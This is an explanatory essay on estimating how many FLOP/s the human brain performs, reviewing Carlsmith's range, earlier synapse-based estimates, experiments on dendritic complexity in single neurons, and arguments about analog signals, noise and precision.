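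Most experts who gave a figure suggested 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which keeps the estimate for learning within the range for synapses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for more, suggesting that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. It may well be the largest, since the figures are for the computation used by algorithms that people invented, and the brain learns some things from far less data than those algorithms need.

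Adding the estimates for synapses, firing and learning would give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith leaves the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. He also assumes that the brain's other signals, including those from glia and slow-acting chemicals, would not add much.

### Why the earlier estimates seem to agree

In 1958, von Neumann assumed that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each able to handle about 14 distinct impressions per second, and got 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second. Most later writers, including the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar, instead multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate.

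| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Allowance per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The four totals are within a factor of 25 of each other, which is close for such a difficult question, but they are versions of one calculation and so don't independently confirm each other. As Carlsmith points out, most estimates of this kind differ mainly in firing rate and synapse count, so if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. The totals also use different units, since a bit, a calculation and a FLOP are different things.

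The agreement is also partly luck. The cortex has far too little energy to sustain average rates of 100 or 200 signals per second. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's total falls to 10¹⁴, Merkle's to 10¹⁵ and Bostrom's to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, while Sarpeshkar's is still 1.2 × 10¹⁶. Correcting the least plausible input widens the spread from a factor of 25 to a factor of 120, because Kurzweil's high firing rate had offset his low synapse count and very simple model of the synapse.

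Merkle also used a more independent method, estimating how much energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and how many synapses it passes on the way. This gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, a fifth of his direct count.

Assumptions about what happens at each signal can change the total much more. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per signal, to cover interactions between inputs on the dendrites, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper limit for simulating a particular person. In 1996 Robert Freitas had calculated that the brain handles about 10¹⁴ bits per second, which he divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers, to get about 10¹² FLOP/s.

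### Estimating from communication

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared the brain with computers by how fast they move information. She used an existing supercomputer test in which the machine builds a large network of points joined by lines, called edges, and searches through it. The score is the number of edges followed per second. In the brain, neurons can stand for the points and synapses for the edges, so a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron, the brain would score between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴. Sequoia, the best computer on the test at the time, scored 0.23 × 10¹⁴, so the brain's estimated score ranged from about equal to Sequoia's to about thirty times as high.

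AI Impacts then converted the score into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers all had fairly similar ratios, about 600 FLOP/s for every edge followed per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate is less independent of the standard calculation than it looks. The brain's score is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate, and the conversion in effect assumes 600 FLOP per spike. That number comes from the balance engineers chose between processors and wiring in a few supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason why evolution would have produced the same balance.

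Christiano's rough comparison with a single chip suggests a much lower figure. If each spike carries about 10 bits, the brain moves around 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. Nvidia's V100 moves more, about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other devices. If the brain is about as well designed for communication as for computation, the V100 should also compute at least as much as the brain, which suggests that the brain performs no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Comparing memory suggests a higher figure. Storing the brain's weights at one byte per synapse would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these communication figures closely and puts little weight on them.

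### Testing the method on a chip

The counting method can give badly wrong answers even for a machine that people understand. A V100 GPU has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, a simulation of every transistor in the 6502, a much older processor, ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer whose clock was about a thousand times faster, so it needed roughly a million clock cycles for each cycle of the original.

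Synapses could be the wrong level of detail in the same way. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns. If the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent one quantity, a computer could store that quantity once and do much less arithmetic. The evidence for this is limited, partly because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may not require many patterns. The chosen parts could also include too little detail. If they leave out something essential, a model built from them won't work at all, and the amount of computation it uses can't be used to estimate the brain's.

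Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough with the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent. These are personal judgments that also draw on other methods, including comparisons with artificial vision systems and limits set by energy. He found the reasons for an estimate below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s stronger than the reasons for one above it.

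He consulted more than 30 experts but warned that they weren't a representative sample, and that his way of finding them probably favored people who expected low figures. He trained in philosophy, and he reported no consensus among neuroscientists or anyone else. Figures were much higher in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into a computer. Most attendees seemed to think emulation would need a level of detail that requires between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. They were also an unusual group, and their goal was more demanding.

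## Experiments on how complex a single neuron is

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s allows each neuron at most as much computation as the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which gives the entire cell one voltage. In a real neuron, the voltage differs from branch to branch, and the dendrites may do a good deal of processing before signals reach the cell body. Carlsmith thinks this dendritic processing is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

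### What dendrites do besides adding

Even a dendrite that worked as a passive cable would not add its inputs exactly, because the charge that enters at a synapse depends on the local voltage. When one excitatory synapse raises that voltage, less charge enters at another active synapse nearby, so two inputs on the same branch tend to have a smaller combined effect than two on different branches.

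Real dendrites also have channels that respond to voltage, and these can reverse the effect. An important one is the NMDA receptor, found at many excitatory synapses. It passes little current unless neurotransmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. Each active synapse therefore makes its neighbors more effective, and enough of them can set off a local spike on their branch, lasting tens of milliseconds. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues simulated a human neuron in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. They found that inputs to one branch had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects until about 35 synapses were active at once, and more beyond that.

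Other dendritic spikes depend on sodium or calcium channels. A spike can also travel backward from the cell body into the branches, and if it meets a strong input there, the cell may fire a burst of spikes.

Dendritic spikes seem to be common. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from living animals and found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Energy is scarce in the brain, so the spikes probably do something important, but their function could be simple. Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith of arguments that some of this dendritic activity boosts signals from distant synapses, which would otherwise fade before reaching the cell body. In that case, the activity would bring the neuron closer to simply adding up its inputs.

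In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a dendritic spike that responds to input in a way no point neuron can. They recorded from neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, in tissue kept alive outside the body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, these spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger, so they were not all-or-nothing.

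A dendrite with such spikes can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. One active input reaches the threshold and produces a large spike, while two overshoot it and produce a small one. A point neuron can't compute XOR. If it fires for either input alone, each weight must be at least the threshold, so the two weights together exceed it and the neuron also fires when both inputs are active.

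The 93-neuron circuit for checking whether an odd number of 32 inputs are active used three neurons for each XOR, and one of Gidon's dendrites could replace all three. This saving is modest in an estimate that spans many powers of ten. Gidon's team recorded the spikes in real neurons but demonstrated XOR in a computer model, so we don't yet know whether a living brain uses it.

### Tests that simple models pass

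Researchers also judge how much dendrites matter by giving a simple model the same input as a neuron and comparing the outputs. The neuron can be a real cell or a compartmental model, a detailed simulation that divides the neuron into many segments, each with its own voltage and channels. Simulations let researchers control every synapse, which they can't do in a real cell, but nobody knows how closely the simulations match real neurons.

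Carlsmith collected many such tests. The tests in the table come from groups led by Panayiota Poirazi, Balázs Ujfalussy, Richard Naud, Eleanor Batty and Niru Maheswaranathan, from joint work by Wulfram Gerstner and Naud, and from a talk by Markus Meister. The retinal cells are ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain.

| Test | Simple model | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poirazi, 2003 | Two-layer network | Detailed model of a pyramidal cell | 94% of variance (82% with one layer) |
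| Ujfalussy, 2018 | Weighted sum passed through one curve | Detailed model of a pyramidal cell | Over 90% accuracy for voltage |
| Gerstner and Naud, 2009 | Threshold model | Real neuron in a living brain | 90.5% of spiking activity |
| Gerstner and Naud, 2009 | Threshold that moves after each spike | Real pyramidal cell in a dish | 59.6% of spikes |
| Gerstner and Naud, 2009 | Threshold that moves after each spike | Real interneuron in a dish | 81.6% of spikes |
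| Naud, 2014 | Two compartments | Real pyramidal cell in a dish | 50% of spikes |
| Meister, 2016 | Filter followed by a curve | Real retinal cell | Correlation of 0.8 |
| Batty, 2017 | Two-layer network with feedback | Real retinal cells | 80% of explainable variance |
| Maheswaranathan, 2019 | Three-layer network | Real retinal cells | Correlation above 0.7 |

In Poirazi's network, each first-layer unit represented a branch, adding up that branch's inputs and passing the total through a smooth curve. A final unit combined the results as the cell body would. A single-layer network explained most of the variation, and adding the branches explained two thirds of the rest. The test was fairly lenient, because the network only had to predict average firing rates. Ujfalussy's test also left out the hardest part, the spikes, and covered only the cell's voltage below the firing threshold.

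In 2020, Toviah Moldwin and Idan Segev trained a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell to sort input patterns into two classes. They used the perceptron rule, an old method for training a single threshold unit. The simulated cell performed about as well as the threshold unit, so its dendrites did little harm but gave it no clear advantage, at least with a learning rule designed for a unit that simply adds its inputs.

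Models of real pyramidal cells did better than the results suggest, because a cell's response to the same input varies and no model could predict every spike. The larger weakness of the results is that Gerstner and Naud's tests in a dish injected current straight into the cell, bypassing the dendrites' processing of synaptic inputs. Naud's 2014 test injected current into both the cell body and the main upper dendrite. After an adjustment for the cell's own variability, the two-compartment model scored 72 percent, close to the best score of 76 percent for tests on the cell body alone. One additional compartment was enough for that dendrite, though injecting current at two points doesn't closely reproduce input from thousands of synapses.

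Retinal cells avoid this problem because the input is light, and the signal it produces passes through the dendrites. Meister's correlation of 0.8 is close to the maximum, since two responses of the real cell to the same film had a correlation of only 0.85 to 0.9. The networks of Batty and Maheswaranathan use far more arithmetic than Meister's model, roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per ganglion cell by Carlsmith's estimates for a whole retina. But they reproduce all the processing between the light and the ganglion cell, which involves several other kinds of cell, so the estimate covers more than one neuron's computation. Retinal cells also lack some of the dendritic processing seen in the cortex.

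It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a good deal about a conversation, such as its volume and the order of the speakers, without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. A neuron model with a high score might similarly miss what matters.

A model might also be more exact than it needs to be. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike in a large simulated network, the pattern of firing reorganized completely within half a second. Real brains tolerate noise that shifts spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of every one. But they do in some places, such as when barn owls use very precise spike times to locate sounds.

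### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The main evidence for complexity comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to find out how large a network is needed to imitate one cortical neuron. The neuron they imitated was a compartmental model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the larger cell types in the cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks to predict, from the input up to a given millisecond, its voltage and whether it would fire.

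The team first tried the method on a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it well. Networks in which every unit connected to every unit of the next layer failed to imitate the layer 5 cell, whatever their size, but a network with seven layers of 128 channels succeeded. Each channel detects a particular pattern of activity over time, and later layers combine those patterns.

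The team measured spike prediction by AUC, the probability that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.991 and explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well, with an AUC of 0.991 and explaining 95 percent of the variation in voltage. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so the cell had not become a point neuron. In a separate test, a network with only four hidden units accurately imitated a single branch, with nine NMDA synapses, of a simulated mouse neuron. The need for a deep network therefore seems to come from many such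 branches acting together.

Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network uses:

- The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition.
- The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million more.
- The total is about 9 million per millisecond, or roughly 10¹⁰ per second.
- Counting the multiplication and the addition separately gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.
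- For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. But the last step is generous because it treats every neuron in the brain, even the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum, like a large cortical cell. If only the 16 billion cortical neurons need such a network, the total falls to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, had reached a similar figure, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post. He argued that dendritic spikes make one neuron similar to a small image-recognition network with two convolutional layers, and he called his estimate a lower bound because it ignored proteins and genes. Its agreement with the later figure is weak evidence because his synapse counts are inconsistent. He attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, where he gave the average neuron 25,000 synapses. If the cerebellum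 holds three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ synapses, yet he listed only 10¹³ for the whole brain.

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper bound on the cell's complexity. They had tried just two kinds of network, and training might have missed a much smaller one that worked. They released their data so that others could look for one.

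### Much smaller imitations

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of the neuron about a thousand times smaller than the seven-layer network. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it has to process the recent input again every millisecond. The smaller model stores about 20 numbers that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer combines these numbers with the new input and updates them.

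A second version, the Branch-ELM, also uses the layout of the dendrites. It adds up the inputs to each of 45 branches and passes only the 45 totals to the small network. This version has 8,104 parameters and matched the accuracy of the seven-layer network, which has about 10 million.

The table converts these sizes into computation, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond and leaving out some smaller operations. It includes the LSTM, an older general-purpose network with memory, for comparison.

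| Imitation of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
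| Smallest Branch-ELM reported | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A better design therefore removed about three of the extra powers of ten, with the same target and standard of accuracy. The estimate for the cortex is now two or three times the top of Carlsmith's range, and further savings look possible. For example, more than half of the Branch-ELM's parameters are synaptic weights, which a well-written program would need only when spikes arrive.

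Spieler and colleagues also fitted a standard point neuron with 1,280 parameters to the same data. It reached an AUC of only 0.912, which is poor because silent milliseconds vastly outnumber spikes, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false spikes than real ones. Their own model became much less accurate when they removed its hidden layer or scrambled which inputs belonged to which branch. The cell they imitated does more than add up its inputs, and it matters where on the dendritic tree an input arrives. Capturing this took about four times as many parameters as the point neuron, far fewer than the millions that the first attempt suggested.

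All of these networks imitate a simulation, so they miss anything a real layer 5 cell does that the compartmental model leaves out.

### The limit set by a branching tree

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a general reason why dendrites shouldn't require too much computation. In many models of dendrites, each section adds up some of the cell's inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The sections form a tree, so each one sends its result toward the cell body rather than to every other section. A tree can't have more points where branches join than it has inputs.

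Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP per addition and a generous 10 for each curve. A point neuron needs 1,000 FLOP to add the inputs and 10 for its final curve, or 1,010 in total. If the dendrites instead form ten sections with 100 inputs each, each section needs 110 FLOP, and the cell body needs 10 to add the results and 10 for its own curve, for a total of 1,120. The ten sections make the neuron considerably more capable but increase the arithmetic by only 11 percent. Even a section for every input would add only 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times what the point neuron uses.

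However, Carlsmith points out that the example processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step, while the estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each input receives one spike per second, the neuron gets about one spike per millisecond and needs one addition to process it. Ten sections that update every millisecond then need 110 FLOP, so the dendrites account for most of the computation.

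At 110 FLOP per millisecond, the dendrites take 110,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is still not alarmingly high. With a hundred sections per neuron, the whole brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range.

Nobody knows the right number of sections. One neuroscientist recalled Bartlett Mel, a co-author of the two-layer study, giving estimates of about five. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2018 modeling study, counts how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without the spikes interfering with each other. It treats that count as a minimum and says the number could approach the total number of branches if the spikes occur at different times.

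The tree argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on any particular experiment, but it assumes that signals flow one way. Spikes also travel back into the branches, which lets distant sections affect one another. Several experts found the argument plausible anyway, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. The Branch-ELM doesn't follow the tree structure either, since its hidden layer mixes the totals from all 45 branches. This mixing may add more arithmetic than the cell's shape requires, or it may be part of why the model works.

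### Why human neurons are harder to imitate

The layer 5 cell in these studies came from a rat. Aizenbud and colleagues, a group that includes Beniaguev, Segev and London, compared rat and human neurons in a 2024 preprint that the journal *PNAS* published in revised form in July 2026. They built compartmental models of 12 pyramidal cells from each species and trained the same three-layer network to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the more complex they considered the cell. Their index is

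complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22.

Size explained much of the difference. Across the 24 cells, the total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the index. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 pyramidal cell total 11.6 millimeters in length on average, compared with 5.5 millimeters in rodents. The human models also had stronger synapses, with NMDA receptors that responded more steeply to voltage. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but didn't close.

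This is evidence against the premise that human brains differ from other brains mainly in the number and connections of their neurons. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a Hebrew University press release, presents the finding as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. That goes well beyond the data, because the study didn't relate the index to any ability. It also compared people with rats, so it can't show whether a chimpanzee's neurons are any simpler than ours. Another group has disputed the measurements behind the steeper human NMDA response.

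The index also exaggerates how much the difference matters for estimates of computation. Converted back to AUCs, the averages are about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network's error was about twice as large for the human cells, but with three layers it scored higher on both species than the 0.991 that Beniaguev's team had accepted as a good fit for their seven-layer network. The comparison is loose, because the newer models had no voltage-dependent sodium or calcium channels in their dendrites and received different inputs. Still, these scores give no reason to think that a human neuron needs thousands of times more computation than a rat's.

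Experiments on living human tissue have found some regularity behind the complexity. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured how strong an input had to be before its effect stopped being additive. This threshold, measured at the cell body, varied linearly with the synapse's distance from the main upper dendrite, and the same linear relationship held throughout the dendritic tree. Rodent neurons followed similar rules. A model could include such a rule with very little code.

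### Prediction and useful computation

Even a perfect measure of how hard a neuron is to predict wouldn't show how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith compares a neuron to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used to do a supercomputer's work. Some of what makes a neuron hard to imitate could likewise be useless to the brain.

Beniaguev's team proposed finding out by training the neuron itself on a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very skeptical that a single cortical neuron could do that. *What can a neuron compute*, a 2026 preprint, tried a version of the test on a simulated cell. Its method, TwinProp, trains a deep network to imitate a detailed neuron model, then uses the network to calculate how to adjust each synapse's strength and position on the dendrites. A model of a rat layer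 5 cell trained this way learned to classify natural images and sounds.

This is better evidence of useful complexity than any prediction score, because the simulated dendrites performed a recognizable task. But a deep network calculated the right strengths and positions, and a living neuron would need some other way to find them. Simple units can also classify images. Ten of them, one for each digit, correctly identify about nine in ten handwritten digits, so the dendrites' advantage over a point neuron with the same inputs is more informative than their success at the task.

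Artificial neurons modeled on dendrites can be useful for more than imitating real neurons. Spieler's team tested theirs on a task called Pathfinder-X, in which a program reads an image's roughly 16,000 pixels one at a time and decides whether a path connects two dots. A single neuron with about 100,000 parameters was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A standard transformer (the type of network behind most language models) failed to learn the task, while two networks designed for long sequences, each with about 600,000 parameters, scored 88 and 98 percent. The neuron in this test had 150 memory units, far more than the 20 or so that imitated the layer 5 cell, and Spieler's team cautioned against drawing conclusions about real neurons from it. Researchers have also trained whole networks of biologically detailed neurons to recognize visual patterns and store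 memories (Machine Learning for Science, 2025).

When researchers know what a neuron's dendrites are for, the function can be much simpler than the mechanism. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body contain many interacting channels that together seem to perform a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program that only had to warn the locust could do the same calculation directly, without simulating the channels.

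## The objection from continuous signals

The locust neuron computes with voltages, which vary smoothly, whereas a digital computer stores every number to a limited number of digits. Some people conclude that a brain can compute things that no digital machine can. If they are right, estimates in FLOP/s are irrelevant, because no amount of digital arithmetic would be enough. A more modest objection is that a digital machine could imitate the brain's continuous signals, but only with far more arithmetic than one would estimate by counting spikes.

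### Networks with exact real numbers

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) provides the best mathematical support for the bolder claim. Its networks have a fixed number of units. At each step, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. The network's inputs and outputs are only zeros and ones, but signals inside it can have any value from 0 to 1.

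What such a network can compute depends on the numbers it uses. If the units could output only 0 or 1, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, the network would be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Graded units whose weights are ordinary fractions can compute anything a Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the network can do more if even one weight can be any real number, including one whose digits go on forever without a pattern. Given enough time, such a network can solve problems that no computer program can solve.

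In a simplified version of the proof, someone numbers all possible computer programs and makes a weight whose nth digit is 2 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every given program stops, but the network can do so by repeatedly multiplying the weight to bring up one digit at a time until it reaches the nth. In the actual proof, the weight holds a list of logic circuits, one for each length of input, and a network of about a thousand units finds the right circuit and runs it. The list is in base 9 and uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the units never have to distinguish two almost equal numbers.

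The extra power therefore comes from the weight, which contains the answers from the start. Nobody could calculate its digits, and we know of no way that evolution or learning could supply them. The weight must also be very precise. The network takes two steps to read each digit, so at one step per millisecond it reaches the 500th digit after a second. By then the weight must be accurate to about one part in 10⁴⁷⁷, while the best atomic clocks are accurate to roughly one part in 10¹⁸.

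Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that the number of bits that matter in each weight grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A digital computer given those bits could do the same work, so the network's advantage comes from the answers stored in its weights rather than from continuity. More elaborate units, such as ones that multiply their inputs together, don't enlarge the set of problems that a network can solve in a reasonable time. Even with exact weights, the networks probably can't solve NP-complete problems quickly.

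Siegelmann and Sontag conceded that their work might not be relevant to human cognition, because many researchers regard neurons as low-precision devices. But they suggested that limited precision might be a problem only for people observing a brain, not for the brain itself. Siegelmann went further in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003), presenting a model more powerful than a Turing machine as a natural model of neural computing.

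### What noise does to the result

That suggestion is hard to maintain, because noise in a brain changes the signals themselves, whether or not anyone is observing. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, added noise to networks like these and required only that the probability of a correct answer exceed one half by some fixed amount. They proved that any ordinary kind of noise, however weak, limits the network to what a finite automaton can compute, even with exact weights and unlimited time. The proof also covers networks of spiking neurons that use the exact times of their spikes.

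Roughly, noise spreads each state of the network over nearby states. Two states that are close enough together lead to almost the same range of later states, so the final answer can't reliably depend on which of them the network was in. The network therefore has only a finite number of states that can reliably lead to different answers.

A finite automaton can tell whether a string of any length has an odd number of ones, but it can't check strings of every length for equal numbers of ones and zeros, because the count it would have to remember can grow without limit. A laptop has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is also a finite automaton and has the same limit. The theorem removes the brain's supposed advantage over digital machines, but it doesn't show that imitating a brain takes little computation, because a finite number of states can still be enormous.

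### The brain's continuous signals

Vision begins with continuous signals. A human eye has about 100 million photoreceptors, and none of them fires spikes. As Carlsmith notes, they release neurotransmitter in a graded way, and so do the bipolar cells that receive their signals. Animals couldn't see without this graded signaling. But the retina converts the result into spikes before sending it to the rest of the brain, along only about a million axons.

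In the cortex, a neuron's voltage shortly before a spike can change how much neurotransmitter the spike releases, at least at terminals fairly close to the cell body. The spike then carries a graded signal as well as an all-or-nothing one. Most of the evidence comes from slices of brain tissue, which have almost no background synaptic activity. In a living brain, the voltage fluctuates constantly, which could make the effect more useful or drown it out.

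Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly, so current flows between them in both directions. They matter in living animals. For example, mice that lack the protein that forms most gap junctions between neurons transmit weaker signals from their rods, the photoreceptors for dim light. In the adult cortex, gap junctions mainly connect inhibitory neurons, which are a minority of cortical neurons.

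Active neurons also create electric fields, which can slightly change the voltage of neighboring neurons. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues reported in 2011 that fields in slices of rat cortex changed this voltage by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when the neurons fired. The clearest example in a living animal is a special case in goldfish, where a field around the neuron that triggers an escape helps keep it from firing.

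Spikes can carry continuous information in their timing. Suppose a neuron fires at most once in a tenth of a second. If only the number of spikes matters, it can send at most one bit. If the receiving neuron can tell when the spike arrived to the nearest millisecond, there are 100 possible times, which can convey about 6.6 bits. Barn owls rely on such timing, but researchers dispute how much the human cortex does. Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, modeled synapses on the path from the eye to the cortex and calculated that each arriving spike conveys 3.58 bits on average. That is well below the 10 bits per spike that Christiano allowed when comparing the brain's communication with a chip's.

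The table gives a rough idea of the computation that each signal would need. The quantities are mostly guesses.

| Signal | Assumption | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Graded signals in photoreceptors | 2 × 10⁸ cells, 1,000 updates per second, 100 FLOP each | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Voltage-dependent release | 1 extra FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Electric fields | 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 updates per second, 2 FLOP each | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
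| Gap junctions | 5 × 10¹¹ junctions, 1,000 updates per second, 4 FLOP each | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spike timing to a tenth of a millisecond | Ten times as many updates of Izhikevich's neuron model | 10¹⁶ |

The figure for fields is low because a program can add up the activity in each small patch of tissue and apply the total to all the neurons there, instead of calculating the effect of every neuron on every other. Gap junctions take more computation because current flows through them all the time, so the program can't save work by updating them only when a neuron spikes. The table's figure for gap junctions is based on ten per neuron throughout the brain. A hundred per neuron would raise it to 2 × 10¹⁶.

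Precise timing needn't take much computation either. A program that processes spikes one by one can store the time of each as an ordinary number. Only a program that advances every neuron in fixed time steps needs the additional updates. All of these figures are within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although gap junctions or fine time steps could raise the total above his central figure of 10¹⁵.

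### How much precision noise allows

The table is based on the assumption that ordinary numbers are precise enough. Simulating continuous signals would take much more computation if a program had to track each one to hundreds of digits, but noise makes the extra digits useless. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that a neuron's voltage has a precision of 6 to 7 bits, or 64 to 128 distinguishable levels. Over a range of about 100 millivolts, the levels are roughly a millivolt apart. An 8-bit number can represent 256 levels, at least twice as many. If rounding changes a signal by much less than the noise does, it is unlikely to remove anything that the rest of the brain could have used.

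A hundred neurons with independent noise can together represent a quantity about ten times as precisely as one neuron can. Independent rounding errors average out in the same way, so this doesn't defeat the argument. A program may also need 16 or 32 bits when it adds up thousands of small inputs, to keep rounding errors from accumulating. Ordinary chips handle that easily.

The brain may also use continuous signals simply to save energy, since noise limits their precision anyway. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) report that engineers consider analog computing more energy-efficient than digital computing up to about 8 bits of precision. The precision Koch estimated is within that range, and natural selection would have favored saving energy.

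Synapses also have limited precision. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes from the axon and experienced nearly the same activity in the dendrite, so they should be equally strong if learning sets synaptic strength exactly. The team used electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, to measure the heads of the spines on which the synapses sat, because the size of the head is a good guide to the strength of the synapse.

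The team found 17 suitable pairs in three rats. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 percent of their average. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines paired at random. Head sizes in the sample varied 60-fold. Dividing that range into steps of about 17 percent gives 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits, and an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right step 69 percent of the time. Raising that accuracy to 76 percent requires wider steps, which reduces the number to 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

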